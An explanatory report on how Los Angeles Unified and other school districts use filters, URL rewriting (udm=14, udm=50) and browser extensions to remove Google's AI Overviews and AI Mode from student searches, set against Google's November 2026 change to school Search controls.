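# How Los Angeles Unified and other school districts block Google's AI Overviews while keeping Google Search

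## What are AI Overviews, and what control over them has Google given schools?

AI Overviews are summaries, written by a generative AI model, that Google places above the ordinary links on its search results page. Google released them to the general public in the United States in May 2024, and they now also appear on students' school laptops. Los Angeles Unified, the country's second-largest school district, and a number of other American districts use filtering software to remove the summaries from student devices while leaving the rest of Google Search working. They use outside software because Google has not given schools a setting that removes the AI and keeps the search engine. The new school controls that Google announced in November 2026 will not include such a setting either.

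### What a student sees after one search

When a seventh-grader searches Google for "why did the Roman Republic fall," an AI Overview may appear near the top of the page, above the usual list of links. It answers the question in a few paragraphs and links to the websites it draws on. Google decides which searches get one, without the student asking. *Google AI Overviews FAQs Including Why You Can't Disable AI Overviews* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2024) reprints a Google FAQ dated June 19, 2024. In it, Google compared AI Overviews to knowledge panels, the fact boxes it has long shown beside search results, and told users that they could not turn AI Overviews off. The FAQ also describes AI Overviews as already available to US users in English, so the 2025 launch date in some later news coverage is wrong.

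The same results page has a tab for AI Mode. If the student clicks it, Google's AI replaces the list of links with a longer answer about Rome, and the student can type follow-up questions. Google launched AI Mode in 2025 and opened it to everyone at once, including education accounts, according to The Next Web.

Gemini is Google's name for both a family of AI models and a chatbot built on them. The chatbot is a separate product from Search, and students have to leave the search page to use it. But Gemini models also power the AI features in Search, so if a district turns off the chatbot, its students will still see text from a Gemini model at the top of their search results. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, pointed out in July 2026 that schools can turn off the chatbot, but neither schools nor parents can turn off the AI answers in Search.

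Google offers a results page without the summaries, which a student opens by clicking "More" at the top of the results and then "Web". This Web view is a plain list of text links, and Google recommended it in 2024 to people who asked how to get rid of AI Overviews. Google also calls it the "Web filter", which can be confused with the filtering software that schools buy. Its web address includes the parameter udm=14, so software can request it directly. People who choose it by hand have to select it again for every search, according to Common Sense Media's *How to Help Kids Stay Safe with Google's AI Search*. Students can also return to the ordinary results page with one click.

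### Accounts, devices and filters

A school district can intervene between a student and a website in three places. One is the student's Google account. Districts that use Google Workspace for Education, a package of email, documents and classroom software, issue these accounts and manage them from a control panel called the Admin console. Administrators use it to sort accounts into organizational units, such as one for each grade band, and to turn services on or off for each unit.

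Districts can also control the laptop, which is usually a Chromebook, a low-cost computer that runs Google's operating system. Google's *Advancing education* promotes central management as an advantage of Chromebooks for schools, since IT staff can set policies and block sites on every device at once. On managed devices, districts can also install browser extensions, small add-ons that read and change web pages.

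Finally, districts have web filters, software that checks what students try to open and that they usually buy from an outside company. Districts had filters long before generative AI, largely because of the Children's Internet Protection Act, which Congress passed in December 2000. The act applies to schools and libraries that accept certain discounts through E-rate, a program overseen by the Federal Communications Commission. E-rate pays between 20 and 90 percent of the cost of internet access and network equipment, with the largest discounts for the poorest communities. In exchange, a school must certify that it runs a "technology protection measure" that blocks obscene images, child sexual abuse images and, on computers that minors use, images harmful to minors. It must also monitor what minors do online and adopt an internet safety policy.

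The filtering requirement covers pictures and does not mention written summaries or AI, so districts have no federal duty to remove AI Overviews. They may still do so, because the act lets local authorities decide what other material is inappropriate for minors. The law is relevant here mainly because most public districts already pay for a filter, run it on student devices and employ someone who knows how to configure it. Blocking AI Overviews can therefore be a matter of adding a rule to that filter.

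### What "off" meant before the new policy

Google's Admin console has for years had a setting that looks like the obvious way to block AI Overviews. The setting, "Search and Assistant", is under "Additional Google services", and administrators can turn it on or off for everyone, for an organizational unit, or for a chosen group of accounts.

Turning the service off does not remove Google Search. Google's *Turn Search and Assistant on or off for users*, as it stood in July 2026, says that people whose service is off can still use some Search features, including AI Overviews. Google does not use information in their accounts to shape the results or save anything to those accounts, and the experience resembles being signed out. The seventh-grader asking about Rome sees nearly the same page, including the summary, whether the service is on or off.

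A district might have good reasons to use the switch to control identity, but it did not help a district that objected to the summaries. The related settings do not help either. One forces SafeSearch, which filters out explicit results. Google's *History and Personalization in Search services for Workspace for Education users* describes others, which determine whether Google stores a student's searches and uses them to tailor what it shows. A district that wanted to remove the summaries had to block Google Search altogether, as The Next Web observed, or find a tool that Google did not make.

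The Gemini chatbot has had a working switch for much longer. When Google brought it to teenagers' school accounts in June 2024, administrators could enable or disable it in the Admin console, as THE Journal's *Google Brings Gemini AI to Teens in the Classroom* (2024) reported. For most of the time since, districts have been able to control Gemini, which students have to open themselves, but not AI Overviews, which appear unasked when students search.

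### August 2026: Gemini arrives in Google Classroom

The dispute that led to the November policy began with the chatbot. Many schools post assignments and collect work on Google Classroom, which Google says is used by more than 150 million students and teachers. On August 4, 2026, Google (2026) announced on its Workspace updates blog that the Gemini tab in Classroom would be open to students of all ages from August 10. Previously, only teachers and adult students in higher education could use it. Students can use the tab to turn class materials into flashcards and practice quizzes, or to ask for guided help with a particular assignment.

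The new tab appeared only where administrators had already given students access to Gemini or to Gemini Notebook, a related tool that builds study guides and audio summaries from documents the user supplies. Google had not switched on a chatbot for every schoolchild in the country, although many people understood it that way. Where a district had turned Gemini in Classroom off, it stayed off. In districts that had allowed either tool, the tab was on by default for all ages, and an administrator who wanted to keep it from under-18s had to put those students in a separate organizational unit and turn it off there.

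Schools complained about the timing as much as the product. In *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026), an Ohio high school principal says he learned of the change from a news story. Google responded that it had published the plan in June and that administrators could turn Gemini off at any time. But a June blog post reaches few principals, and the first weeks of term are a bad time to evaluate new software. Robbie Torney, who works on AI assessments at Common Sense Media, told Jiang that the rollout "defaults to adoption rather than permission." Microsoft had chosen the opposite default for its chatbot, Copilot, which stays off in school accounts until an administrator enables it for students aged 13 or over.

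### November 2026: Search joins the list

Google reversed its default three months later. On November 3, Chris Phillips, the company's vice president for education, described the change in a blog post, *Designing responsible AI for learning* (2026). Gemini, Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Classroom and Google Search will start out "entirely off" for K-12 students (post quoted in Schwartz, 2026, *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools*) and stay off unless an administrator enables them. Phillips presented the change as a response to requests for more control from schools, teachers, researchers and policymakers.

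Critics of the August rollout had wanted roughly that for the three Gemini products, but the inclusion of Search was a surprise. Phillips told *The New York Times* that "Search and A.I. are deeply integrated," and that students in a school that has banned AI would lose Search and see a message from their school saying it is unavailable. LA School Report's *New AI 'Ultimatum' Sparks Concern Over Google's Power in California Schools* (2026) quotes him as saying at a press briefing that a school that "simply wants AI off" can choose "to not have Search on at all." Districts that already filter AI Overviews provide some evidence on whether Search and AI are technically inseparable.

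Google says that Gemini, Gemini Notebook and Search will have separate switches, and that a school can turn on one, two or all of them. Early coverage had suggested that schools would have to accept the whole Gemini package to keep Search. New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, whose administration had imposed a one-year moratorium on generative AI through eighth grade, accused Google of using "its monopoly power to force AI into our public schools." Google posted its clarification that afternoon, and *Google will cut Search for K-12 students* (Rijo, 2026) reproduces part of it.

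Google's clarification was not much of a retreat, though some outlets took it for one. *Google clarifies school AI policy, but dispute over student searches remains* (2026), a staff report on the New York news site FingerLakes1.com, notes that Google told the technology site Ars Technica that its policy had not changed. A district may refuse the chatbot and keep Search, but Search will still include AI Overviews and AI Mode. Rogelberg (2026) confirms in *Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access* that schools will not be able to disable either one. The clarification therefore resolved the matter for districts that objected to the chatbot, but not for those that objected to AI-written answers in search results.

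Google is also changing the AI in school Search with a feature called Guided Learning. When Google's systems classify a query as a request for certain kinds of homework help, such as a pasted physics problem or a request to write a book report, Search will take the student through the problem in steps and withhold the finished answer. Google planned to start with a pilot in selected US schools in late November. According to a report by Al Landes, excerpted in *Google Ties Search in Schools to Gemini* (Tsai, 2026), schools that enable Search will choose between this mode and the public version. Guided Learning might well address the complaint that AI does students' homework for them, but it is still generative AI, so it does not help a district whose rules exclude generative AI altogether.

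The start date is less certain than many headlines suggest. Google's blog post gives no date and promises schools more details "in the coming months." *The New York Times* reported that the switch would come early in 2027, and an LA School Report article, written by reporters at the California education site EdSource, puts it in January. But according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google To Turn Off its AI Tools For School Children By Default* (2026), Google told the news agency AFP that it had not set a date and that the controls would start in the United States before going worldwide. Early 2027 is the best available estimate, and a district planning for January is relying on a single report. The policy itself seems settled for now. On December 1, *How are schools responding to Google’s AI Search controversy?* (Merod, 2026) still described schools' choice as Search with AI or no Search.

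The word "off" will therefore mean something quite different in the Admin console from what it meant in the summer of 2026:

| Position of the switch | "Search and Assistant", July 2026 | Planned Search control for K-12 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| On | Search linked to the student's account, with AI Overviews | Search with Google's AI features, including Guided Learning |
| Off | Signed-out Search, still with AI Overviews | No Search, and a message that it is unavailable |

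Under the old arrangement, a district could leave the Search setting off, let students search anonymously, and use its filter to remove the AI summaries from the results page. Once the change takes effect, students will not get a results page unless an administrator turns Search on. To keep filtering out the summaries, a district such as Los Angeles would therefore have to opt in, at least formally, to Google's Search with AI included.

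## How can a filter remove the AI summary and leave the search results?

Districts that want Google's links without the AI Overview have to change the search request or the results page before the student sees the results. Filters and browser extensions can do this, but they rely on details of Google's search page that Google can change without notice. AI Mode is easier to block than AI Overviews because students have to request it and the request has a recognizable address. Los Angeles has not announced which method it uses, but *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey, 2026) reports that the district probably relied on an outside company's tool.

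### From the address bar to the finished page

When the seventh-grader searches for "why did the Roman Republic fall," this time on a school Chromebook, Chrome turns the words into a web address that begins `google.com/search?q=` and continues with the query. The part after the question mark consists of parameters, short labelled values that determine what Google's servers send back. `q` holds the search words, and `udm` selects the type of results page. A browser setting or an extension can change these parameters before the request leaves the laptop, the earliest point at which a district can act.

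HTTPS, the standard encryption for websites, hides the search words and other parameters as the request travels to Google, so a network filter can usually read only the name of the site, www.google.com. To read the full address, the filter has to decrypt the request, then encrypt it again before passing it on. This works only if the district has installed the filter's certificate on the laptop, a digital credential that makes the browser trust the filter. IT staff can do that easily on managed devices, but not on a student's own phone. Once the filter has the full address, it can block the request or rewrite it.

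Google's servers run the search and decide whether to add an AI Overview, and districts can't control this step. They can't control it for AI Mode either, because Google generates those answers on its own servers as part of Search, according to *How to Block AI Mode in Google Search*, a guide from xFanatical, which sells a browser extension to schools.

The browser may load the page of links first, then fetch the AI summary with a second request in the background. A filter that decrypts traffic can block the second request and let the first one through.

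Finally, the browser assembles the page, and an extension can hide or delete parts of it. Some web filters also work at this stage. Gaggle (2026), which sells safety software to schools, advertises one that analyzes page content as it loads.

### Why blocking a website does not work

School filters do much of their blocking by domain, the name of the site a student is trying to reach. The Gemini chatbot has its own domain, gemini.google.com, so a district can block it without blocking Search.

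Google serves its search results, the AI summaries above them, and AI Mode from www.google.com, so blocking that domain removes all three. The firewall manufacturer SonicWall explains in *How to Block Google AI button* that its content-filtering engine cannot block AI Mode for this reason. Filters that sort websites into categories have the same problem because they class google.com as a search engine. A district that blocks the "generative AI" category will still let AI Mode through unless the filter company has written a rule that examines the rest of the address.

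Chrome's browser settings do not help much. In January 2026, a community manager on the Android Enterprise forum told YakovVoloch, in the thread *Removing completely the use AI Mode from Google search widget*, that browser policies do not change Google's search page, and suggested the Workspace settings instead. But Google acknowledges that the Workspace setting for Search does not remove AI Overviews either. A district therefore needs a tool that can distinguish between parts of the same website.

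### Blocking AI Mode by its address

When a student clicks the AI Mode tab, the browser requests a Google address that contains `udm=50`. Addresses for ordinary searches don't contain it, so a filter can block AI Mode and still allow those searches.

Cisco's *Block Google AI Mode in the Secure Web Appliance* shows how to set this up on a proxy, a machine that web requests pass through on their way to the internet. The administrator first creates a category containing google.com and instructs the appliance to decrypt traffic in it. A second category contains this pattern:

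`google\.com.*udm=50`

The backslash makes the dot an ordinary full stop, and `.*` stands for any run of characters, so the pattern matches any address with `udm=50` anywhere after google.com. The administrator sets the appliance to block addresses in the second category. In Cisco's sample log, the appliance blocks an AI Mode search for "cisco live", and the user gets a notice that the page is blocked. All other Google traffic still works.

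In the search about Rome, the rule stops the student from opening AI Mode but leaves the AI Overview on the ordinary results page.

Other firewall companies use nearly the same rule. vshahrokhkhani's version for Fortinet's FortiGate firewalls also looks for `udm=50` in Google addresses and works only if the firewall decrypts the traffic. SonicWall adds that administrators should disable QUIC, a newer way of carrying web traffic that Chrome often uses with Google's sites. Many firewalls cannot decrypt QUIC, so the rule may never take effect unless they block it, which makes the browser fall back to a connection they can decrypt. A user in the Palo Alto Networks forum thread *looking to block google ai mode* reports needing both to decrypt traffic and to block QUIC.

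The rule would also fail if Google changed the number. In *Google Search AI Mode*, a guide for customers of the security company Netskope, Singh (2025) warns that Google may change the `udm` value for AI Mode or add new values. Broadcom's *Edge SWG policy to block AI Mode search in the Google search*, a guide to another filtering product, has a similar warning. Google has not published a complete list of values, so Singh's list of 17 known values comes from research and observation. It includes `2` for images, `12` for news, `14` for the Web view and `50` for AI Mode.

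Some companies handle this upkeep themselves. In SonicWall's instructions, administrators switch on two "signatures", traffic patterns that the company supplies for recognizing Google's AI. The instructions do not mention `udm`. Broadcom announced in *WebPulse Categorization Update For Google AI Mode* that from March 24, 2026, its categorization service would class searches containing `udm=50` as generative AI and leave the categories of ordinary searches unchanged. A district that already blocks the generative AI category should not have to maintain its own pattern, but it relies on the company to notice when Google changes something.

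In the Netskope forum thread *How do you block the AI Mode button in Chrome*, one administrator recommends a `udm=50` rule and another reports trying it without success. Part of the difficulty is that the second administrator wanted to remove the AI Mode button, and blocking an address does not remove the button that leads to it. Students can still click the button, even if they only get a block notice.

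Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* describes how users on phones and tablets can also reach AI Mode by expanding an AI Overview and typing a follow-up question. Cisco's sample log covers a search from Google's home page, so a district with tablets would want to test the mobile route separately.

An extension can do the same job without decryption because the full address is already readable inside the browser. In *Replace Google AI search with basic web search*, antiproduct offers a Chrome extension that changes `udm=50` to `udm=14` in the address, so students who click AI Mode get a plain list of links and no block notice. The developer works at a school and wanted to stop students from searching for something and then clicking AI Mode for the answer. According to its description, the extension does not block AI Overviews.

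### Blocking the request that fetches the summary

An AI Overview is harder to catch because the student's request looks like any other search. A network filter has to look for the summary in Google's response.

*Google Search AI Overview* (Singh, January 2026) describes one way to block the summary and keep the results. Google loads the summary separately from the main results so that the page does not freeze while the AI is working. The browser fetches the summary with a background request to `www.google.com/async/folsrch`, where "folsrch" stands for "follow-up search", according to Singh. The administrator creates a filter category for that address and blocks it. The summary should then be missing from the page, and students do not get a block notice because they never knowingly requested the address.

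This would be the most precise of the network methods if it worked consistently, but it may not. When it works, the seventh-grader loses only the AI text and keeps the links, pictures and fact boxes about Rome. According to a note in Singh's guide, Google can deliver the summary by other routes when the first is blocked, either from a different internal address or inside the main search response. The note says that the rule "does not guarantee 100% effectiveness" and that Netskope's current product cannot control what Google displays within the results.

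The summary is harder to remove if it arrives in the same response as the links. A filter that can only allow or block whole requests would then have to block the search results too. To remove only the summary, a tool has to edit the page or request a different one.

In *How to Block Google AI Overview*, BrianThomas (2025) asked Netskope's forum in November for a way to block the summaries without blocking Search. Singh replied with the guide on February 4, 2026, and the note was in place by then. BrianThomas answered the same day that the block was "not particularly effective" because Google kept changing its traffic pattern, as stated in the note. He had found this in his own tests before he posted the question.

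One administrator in the thread about the AI Mode button is more positive, reporting that the `udm=50` and `folsrch` rules work when a district uses both, except on some overviews that he thinks Google has prepared in advance. The administrator he was advising added both rules, cleared the browser's cache and saw no change. Google may have been delivering summaries to them in different ways, or one of them may have set up the rules incorrectly, but neither posted enough detail to tell. I give more weight to Netskope's own admission, since a company has little reason to understate what its product can do.

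### Sending every search to the Web view

A district can also request the Web view, Google's links-only results page without the AI, by adding `udm=14` to the search address. Anyone can open this page the same way, which complicates Google's argument that Search and AI are too deeply integrated to separate, though that may well be true of the default results page.

The simplest way to use it is to change the browser's default search engine. 9to5Google gives the template for Chrome, Edge and related browsers:

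`{google:baseURL}search?q=%s&udm=14`

The browser puts the student's words in place of `%s`, so every search from the address bar opens in the Web view. Administrators can apply a default search engine to all managed Chrome browsers at once. But the setting does not affect searches that students type on Google's home page, and students can still click from the Web view to the ordinary results.

Apple's Safari has no easy equivalent, as 9to5Google notes, which is a problem for schools that use iPads. Safari does not let administrators edit the address it uses for Google searches, and iPad management software controls device settings, not website content. These schools need a different browser, a different search engine or a filter that can change the request on the network.

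Broadcom's guide includes a set of rules for that last option. The filter adds `udm=14` to any Google search that has no `udm` value and changes any existing value to 14. The rules therefore cover both AI Overviews and AI Mode, however the student started the search. The filter has to decrypt the traffic first, and it also has to rewrite addresses, which not all filters can do. BrianThomas knew about `udm=14` when he wrote to Netskope's forum but couldn't find a way to make Netskope's product add it.

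Tech.co's *How to Turn off AI Summaries With Google Search’s ‘Web’ Filter* lists knowledge panels, featured snippets (short extracts from a website that Google displays above the links) and shopping results among the other features the Web view removes. The seventh-grader would get links about the Roman Republic but no fact box with its dates. Some teachers might prefer that, but younger children who struggle to choose among links may find the Web view harder to use.

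Broadcom's rules, as written, would also interfere with image searches. According to Singh's list, the Images tab uses `udm=2`, and the filter replaces any `udm` number with 14. A student who clicked Images would therefore get text links. The same would happen with the tabs for videos, news and books. A district could write exceptions for the tabs it wants to keep, but it would have to know their `udm` numbers and check that they still worked.

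Google could change the number 14 as easily as the number 50. But this method is more dependable than blocking `folsrch`, because the Web view is a public feature that Google recommends to users, while `folsrch` is an internal part of the page. If Google changed the Web view's address, people outside schools would quickly notice and find the new one.

Some extensions change the search words and leave `udm` alone. Chrome Web Store's *Block AI Overview* describes one that adds `-AI` to the end of every query, which its developer considers more stable than hiding part of the page. A minus sign normally excludes a word from a Google search. The developer of a similar tool on Firefox Browser Add-ons warns that the technique removes results containing the word "ai", which would make it a poor choice for a class studying artificial intelligence.

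### Hiding the summary in the browser

Extensions can also hide the summary after Google's page loads. A web page consists of labelled blocks, and the extension finds the one that holds the AI Overview by its label or position. It then applies a style rule that stops the browser from displaying that block. The Chrome Web Store listing for *Bye Bye, Google AI*, an extension with 100,000 users, describes this technique. The links, pictures and fact boxes remain on the page, and the district does not need to decrypt any traffic.

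Timing can be a problem because Google may add the summary after the rest of the page has loaded. Grivi's *DeSlop* describes an extension that watches the page for changes and hides the summary as soon as it starts to arrive. The developer of the Firefox tool warns that users of its page-removal mode might briefly see the summary on a slow connection.

Safe Doc, xFanatical's extension, is a version of this approach for schools. The district installs it on students' Chrome browsers and configures it in the Admin console, under the settings for Chrome apps and extensions. xFanatical's *Turning Off AI Overviews In Google Search Using Safe Doc* gives the setting that administrators add:

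`"BlockGoogleSearchAIOverview": { "Value": true }`

A separate setting, `BlockGoogleSearchAIMode`, blocks AI Mode. These settings control the extension, not Google Search itself. Google's console delivers them to the extension, which does the blocking.

On April 15, 2026, a Safe Doc customer reported that the first setting had stopped working. Thavrani (2026), in *Safe Docs Not blocking AI Overview despite the setting being on*, wrote that students could see AI Overviews again even though both settings were still set to true. The extension still hid AI Mode. Thavrani suspected that Google had changed its search page, and mentioned noticing the problem "again", which suggests it had happened before.

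Jason Huang, a product manager at xFanatical, replied two hours later that the block worked in the company's tests, and posted a screen recording. He agreed that Google sometimes updates its search engine and might be releasing a new version gradually. He asked Thavrani to check that the student's browser had received the setting, and offered to investigate and provide a fix if it had. The public thread ends there, so the cause remains unknown.

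Both accounts could be accurate. If Google was introducing a new page to some users before others, the company's test computer and the student's Chromebook would have received different versions that afternoon. Such faults are hard to catch because a company can test its product and find nothing wrong while some customers' students still see the summaries. It makes sense for a district to run its own checks, on student devices and with student accounts, and to repeat them after Google updates the page.

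The developer of Block AI Overview also writes that hiding extensions tend to break when Google changes its layout and the names of its page elements. Rubin reports in *Google Says Schools Can’t Have Search Without AI* that the technology director of a Michigan district has published a hiding extension. Its instructions describe such changes as frequent and explain how to fix the extension afterward and how to prevent students from switching it off.

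A browser extension on a managed Chromebook works on any network, including at home, while a filter installed at the school covers only traffic that passes through it. But a Chrome extension doesn't work in Safari on an iPad, or in a browser on a student's own phone. Districts with several kinds of device may need more than one method.

### Hiding a summary and preventing one

Filter companies use words such as "block", "disable" and "turn off" for tools that do different things. When an extension hides an AI Overview, Google has already received the search, generated the summary and sent it to the laptop. The text remains in the page, and a student who can turn off the extension or open the browser's developer tools may be able to read it. Some extensions delete the text from the page instead, but only after it has arrived.

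Blocking `udm=50` on the network prevents the AI answer because the request never reaches Google. With the Web view, Google receives the search but probably doesn't write a summary, since the page doesn't display one. Outsiders can't confirm this, because Google's help page describes only what the Web view displays and they can't observe what happens on Google's servers. Blocking `folsrch` stops the browser from collecting the summary, but Google already has the student's search by then and may have started writing the summary.

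Whether hiding the summary is enough depends on the district's aim. If teachers want students to read sources and form their own answers, hiding the summary works as well as preventing Google from generating it, provided it stays hidden. Hiding it is not enough if the district has promised parents that no generative AI will process students' searches. With either approach, Google still receives the search terms, which it needs to return results.

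### Choosing between the methods

A hiding extension, with a `udm=50` rule to deal with AI Mode, is probably the best choice for a district that uses managed Chromebooks and wants to keep the normal results page. The Web view is more dependable if the district can accept a plainer page. Blocking `folsrch` is hard to recommend by itself because the company that published the instructions does not vouch for the result. Fakes wrote in *Block Google AI Summary*, a request to the filter company Lightspeed, that there was no reliable way to block the summaries at all. That is too pessimistic about the Web view, but fair for methods that try to keep everything else on the page.

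| Method | Reliability | Upkeep | Devices covered | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block `udm=50` on the network | Good for AI Mode if decryption works; no effect on AI Overviews | Low, until Google changes the number; some filter companies maintain the rule | Managed devices whose traffic passes through the filter | AI Mode button may remain and lead to a block notice; filter can read decrypted traffic |
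| Block `async/folsrch` on the network | Poor, because Google can deliver the summary by other routes | High, with repeated testing | Managed devices whose traffic passes through the filter | Few on the page; filter can read decrypted traffic |
| Rewrite searches to `udm=14` | Good while Google keeps the Web view at this address | Low to moderate, with exceptions for image and other searches | Browsers with an editable search address, or managed devices behind a filter that can rewrite addresses | No fact boxes or featured snippets; broad rules also disable image, video and news searches |
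| Hide the summary with an extension | Good until Google changes its page, then summaries can reappear | High, usually for the extension's developer | Browsers with the extension installed, at school and at home | Summary may flash up briefly; Google still generates and sends it |

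## Who was removing AI results before Google's announcement, and who has followed?

At least two American school districts, Fairfax County Public Schools in Virginia and Niles Community Schools in Michigan, built their own tools for removing AI Overviews before Google's announcement of November 3, 2026. At least one other school relied on xFanatical's Safe Doc. Two established filter companies were slower. Lightspeed was still reviewing customers' requests in August 2026. Securly, which sells web-filtering and monitoring software to schools, had a setting for AI Mode by May but did not extend it to AI Overviews until November 4. Los Angeles Unified removed AI Overviews later that month.

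### What administrators asked for

*Feature Request*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes a school that had already blocked the Gemini chatbot and wanted to restrict AI Mode too. The administrator who managed the school's Google accounts contacted Google's support staff, who confirmed that the Admin console had no control for AI Mode. Students could therefore still reach much the same chatbot through a button on every Google search page. The post describes AI Mode as new, so it probably dates from 2025.

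Other administrators asked their filter companies to block the AI results. On Lightspeed's public board for feature suggestions, Fakes asked for a way to block the AI summaries because they can often give students "incorrect, misleading or inappropriate content." In a separate request, *Block Google AI Mode*, McCleary pointed out that Google's admin settings offered no way to disable AI Mode. He was using a Chrome extension called AI-Free Zone in the meantime and wanted Lightspeed to build the same control into its filter.

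Fakes objects to what the summaries contain, so Google could in principle satisfy him by making them more accurate and better suited to children. McCleary wants a switch and gives no view on the quality of the answers, so improving them would not meet his request.

McCleary's request still had no status in March 2026. By August, Lightspeed had merged it into Fakes's and marked the combined request "under review", which doesn't commit the company to anything. The combined request covers both AI Mode, which is easy to block because it has a recognizable address, and AI Overviews, which are hard to block because they don't have one.

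Two posts are too few to show how many of Lightspeed's customers wanted the feature, but they fit a wider pattern. In November 2025, a year before Google announced its new policy, an administrator asked on Netskope's forum for a way to block AI Overviews. These administrators wanted to keep Google's links without the AI, which the choice Google later offered them does not allow.

### What filter companies could block, and when

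School filters could block AI websites before Google released AI Overviews to the public. The filter company GoGuardian (2023) announced on August 2 that administrators could block or allow a whole category of "Artificial Intelligence Tools" with one switch. The category covers AI products with their own websites, but not the AI summaries that Google began adding to its results page nine months later.

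GoGuardian's help pages from July 2026 also describe a more precise tool that lets administrators write rules for particular addresses, paths and search terms, and test how a rule would affect a given student before applying it. If those rules can match the `udm` part of an address, administrators could block AI Mode this way, though not AI Overviews.

The table gives the earliest date on record for each tool. Some of these dates come from a help page or a customer's message, so those tools may be older.

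| Tool | Earliest date on record | AI Mode | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoGuardian's AI category | August 2, 2023 | No | No |
| Netskope's `folsrch` rule | January 2026 | No | Unreliably |
| Hide AI Overview, from Niles, Michigan | January 23, 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Gaggle's page screening | February 19, 2026 | Harmful content only | Harmful content only |
| xFanatical's Safe Doc | March 24, 2026 | Yes | Yes, with failures |
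| Securly's AI Mode setting | May 2026 | Yes | From November 4, 2026 |
| Fairfax County's plug-in | September 2026 | Not reported | Yes |

Several companies dealt with AI Mode first, probably because it is easier to block. Cisco's instructions for its web proxy and vshahrokhkhani's instructions for Fortinet's firewalls cover AI Mode but not AI Overviews. In May 2026, Securly's *configuring settings* listed an option to restrict Google's "AI-powered mode" among routine choices such as keyword scanning and flagging searches about guns.

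xFanatical was an exception, with one Safe Doc setting for each product. At least one school was using both by March 24, 2026. That afternoon Thavrani, writing from a Canadian email address, reported that students could see AI Overviews again, although Safe Doc was still hiding AI Mode. The company reproduced the fault within an hour and released a corrected version the next day, warning that it might take up to three business days to reach every student's device. Thavrani confirmed on March 26 that the block was working.

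The summaries returned on April 15, this time in a form that the company could not reproduce. The school had lost its block twice in just over three weeks. The school did not have to repair the extension itself in March, which is an advantage for a school without programmers. But Thavrani, not xFanatical, discovered both failures, and a school that never checked its students' screens might have missed them.

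Another participant in the March discussion, Nathan Geer of the Carey School in San Mateo, California, wrote that he had blocked AI Overviews with Google's admin controls by following Gemini's instructions. He did not name the setting. It is unlikely to have been the Search switch, because Google's help page says that AI Overviews remain available when that switch is off. He may instead have used the admin console to block a web address or change the browser's default search engine.

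Gaggle's filter addresses a different complaint, which the company described in its announcement of February 19, 2026: students were using AI Mode and other AI tools to get material their school's filter would normally block. A filter that checks only which site a student has opened can miss this because the student never leaves Google. Gaggle's filter examines the content of each page as it loads, including AI answers, and blocks what it classifies as harmful or inappropriate.

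Gaggle's filter would presumably allow an ordinary summary of why the Roman Republic fell. It may suit a district mainly worried about dangerous content, but it does little for one that wants students to read sources and work out their own answers, or one whose rules exclude generative AI altogether.

Securly began filtering AI Overviews on November 4, the day after Google's announcement, but it probably didn't build and test the feature overnight. Tammy Wincup, Securly's chief executive, told Rubin that the company had been working on AI filters for about two years. She was surprised that Google's policy caused such an outcry, because filter companies had had to "hack all of these pieces to make them school appropriate for decades." Wincup has a product to sell, but the history of school filtering largely supports her claim.

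The setting is still called Restrict AI Mode, even though it now covers AI Overviews as well, so an administrator looking to remove the summaries could easily miss it. Districts that had already switched it on to block AI Mode presumably lost the summaries too, without making a separate decision.

News coverage blurred the same distinction. Securly's newsroom quotes a November 3 Education Week article that mentions Securly's feature for blocking "AI content in Google searches." According to the company's dates, the setting did not cover AI Overviews until November 4, so a district using it before then would still have seen summaries at the top of its results.

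### Fairfax County's plug-in

Fairfax County, the ninth-largest school district in the country, is the largest known to have removed AI Overviews before Google's announcement. It developed a browser extension that hides AI-generated answers in students' search results. The Wall Street Journal reported on the extension in September 2026, according to Rubin, so it existed at least a month before Google told schools they could not have Search without AI. Rubin puts the gap at "months".

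She does not say what day the plug-in reached students' laptops, whether it covers every grade, or whether it blocks AI Mode. If Fairfax's plug-in has worked for a year on every student's laptop, that would be good evidence that a large district can maintain a tool that hides AI results. A trial of a few weeks in a few schools would be much weaker evidence, especially since xFanatical's customers saw their block fail twice in one spring.

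If the Fairfax plug-in works like other extensions that hide AI summaries, Google still generates them. The plug-in would then make students open the links, but their searches would still go to a generative AI model.

The evidence that the plug-in exists is good, though most of it comes from one source. Ortutay and colleagues attribute their mention of the plug-in to "multiple published reports," so their article does not confirm it independently. Rubin got a statement from Fairfax and reports no objection from the district to the Journal's description. The district said it was reviewing Google's changes and how they might affect its future decisions on education technology.

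### The free extension from Niles

Jim Tyler, director of technology at Niles Community Schools in Michigan, published a free Chrome extension that anyone can use, called Hide AI Overview, on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. In *Hide AI Overview*, the extension's page in Chrome's online store, Tyler (2026) describes its purpose as getting students to "engage with primary sources." The version there is dated January 23, 2026, more than nine months before Google's announcement. It removes both AI Overviews and AI Mode but leaves the ordinary results.

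Because the extension's source code is public, another district's staff can read it before installing the extension on thousands of laptops, a sensible precaution with any extension that can read and change the pages students visit. They can also repair it themselves when Google changes its search page, without waiting for Tyler. The instructions cover installing it on a single computer or, through the Admin console, across a whole district.

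It is hard to tell how many schools have done so. Chromeboard's *Hide Ai Overview* (2026), a listing on an independent site that tracks extensions, showed more than 2,000 users in February, within weeks of the January version. Those users could be students in Niles, students in other districts or adults who dislike AI Overviews. Rubin reported in November that nobody knew whether any schools were using the extension. Niles had built a tool by January, but it is less certain whether classrooms use it.

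Rubin suggests that district leaders may care more about who should have to separate Search from AI than about whether the two can be separated. The early cases support her. Fairfax and Niles each had someone who could write an extension, and Thavrani's school found a company that would maintain one. A small district with no programmer can install Tyler's extension for free, but somebody there still has to notice when it stops working. If Google offered its own switch, all of these schools could stop doing that work.

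### Schools that blocked only AI Mode

A district that says it has blocked Google's AI may mean only AI Mode. In a Change.org petition, *stop google ai overview on school devices*, one student complained that their school had blocked AI Mode on its devices but not AI Overviews, which the student considered "basically the same thing" and even easier to reach. The student wrote that others were using the summaries for schoolwork and that teachers had no way to stop them while the browser allowed it.

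An AI Overview often answers a homework question about Rome in a few paragraphs at the top of the page, without the student clicking anything. If a district wants to stop students from copying AI answers, blocking only AI Mode still leaves many of those answers available.

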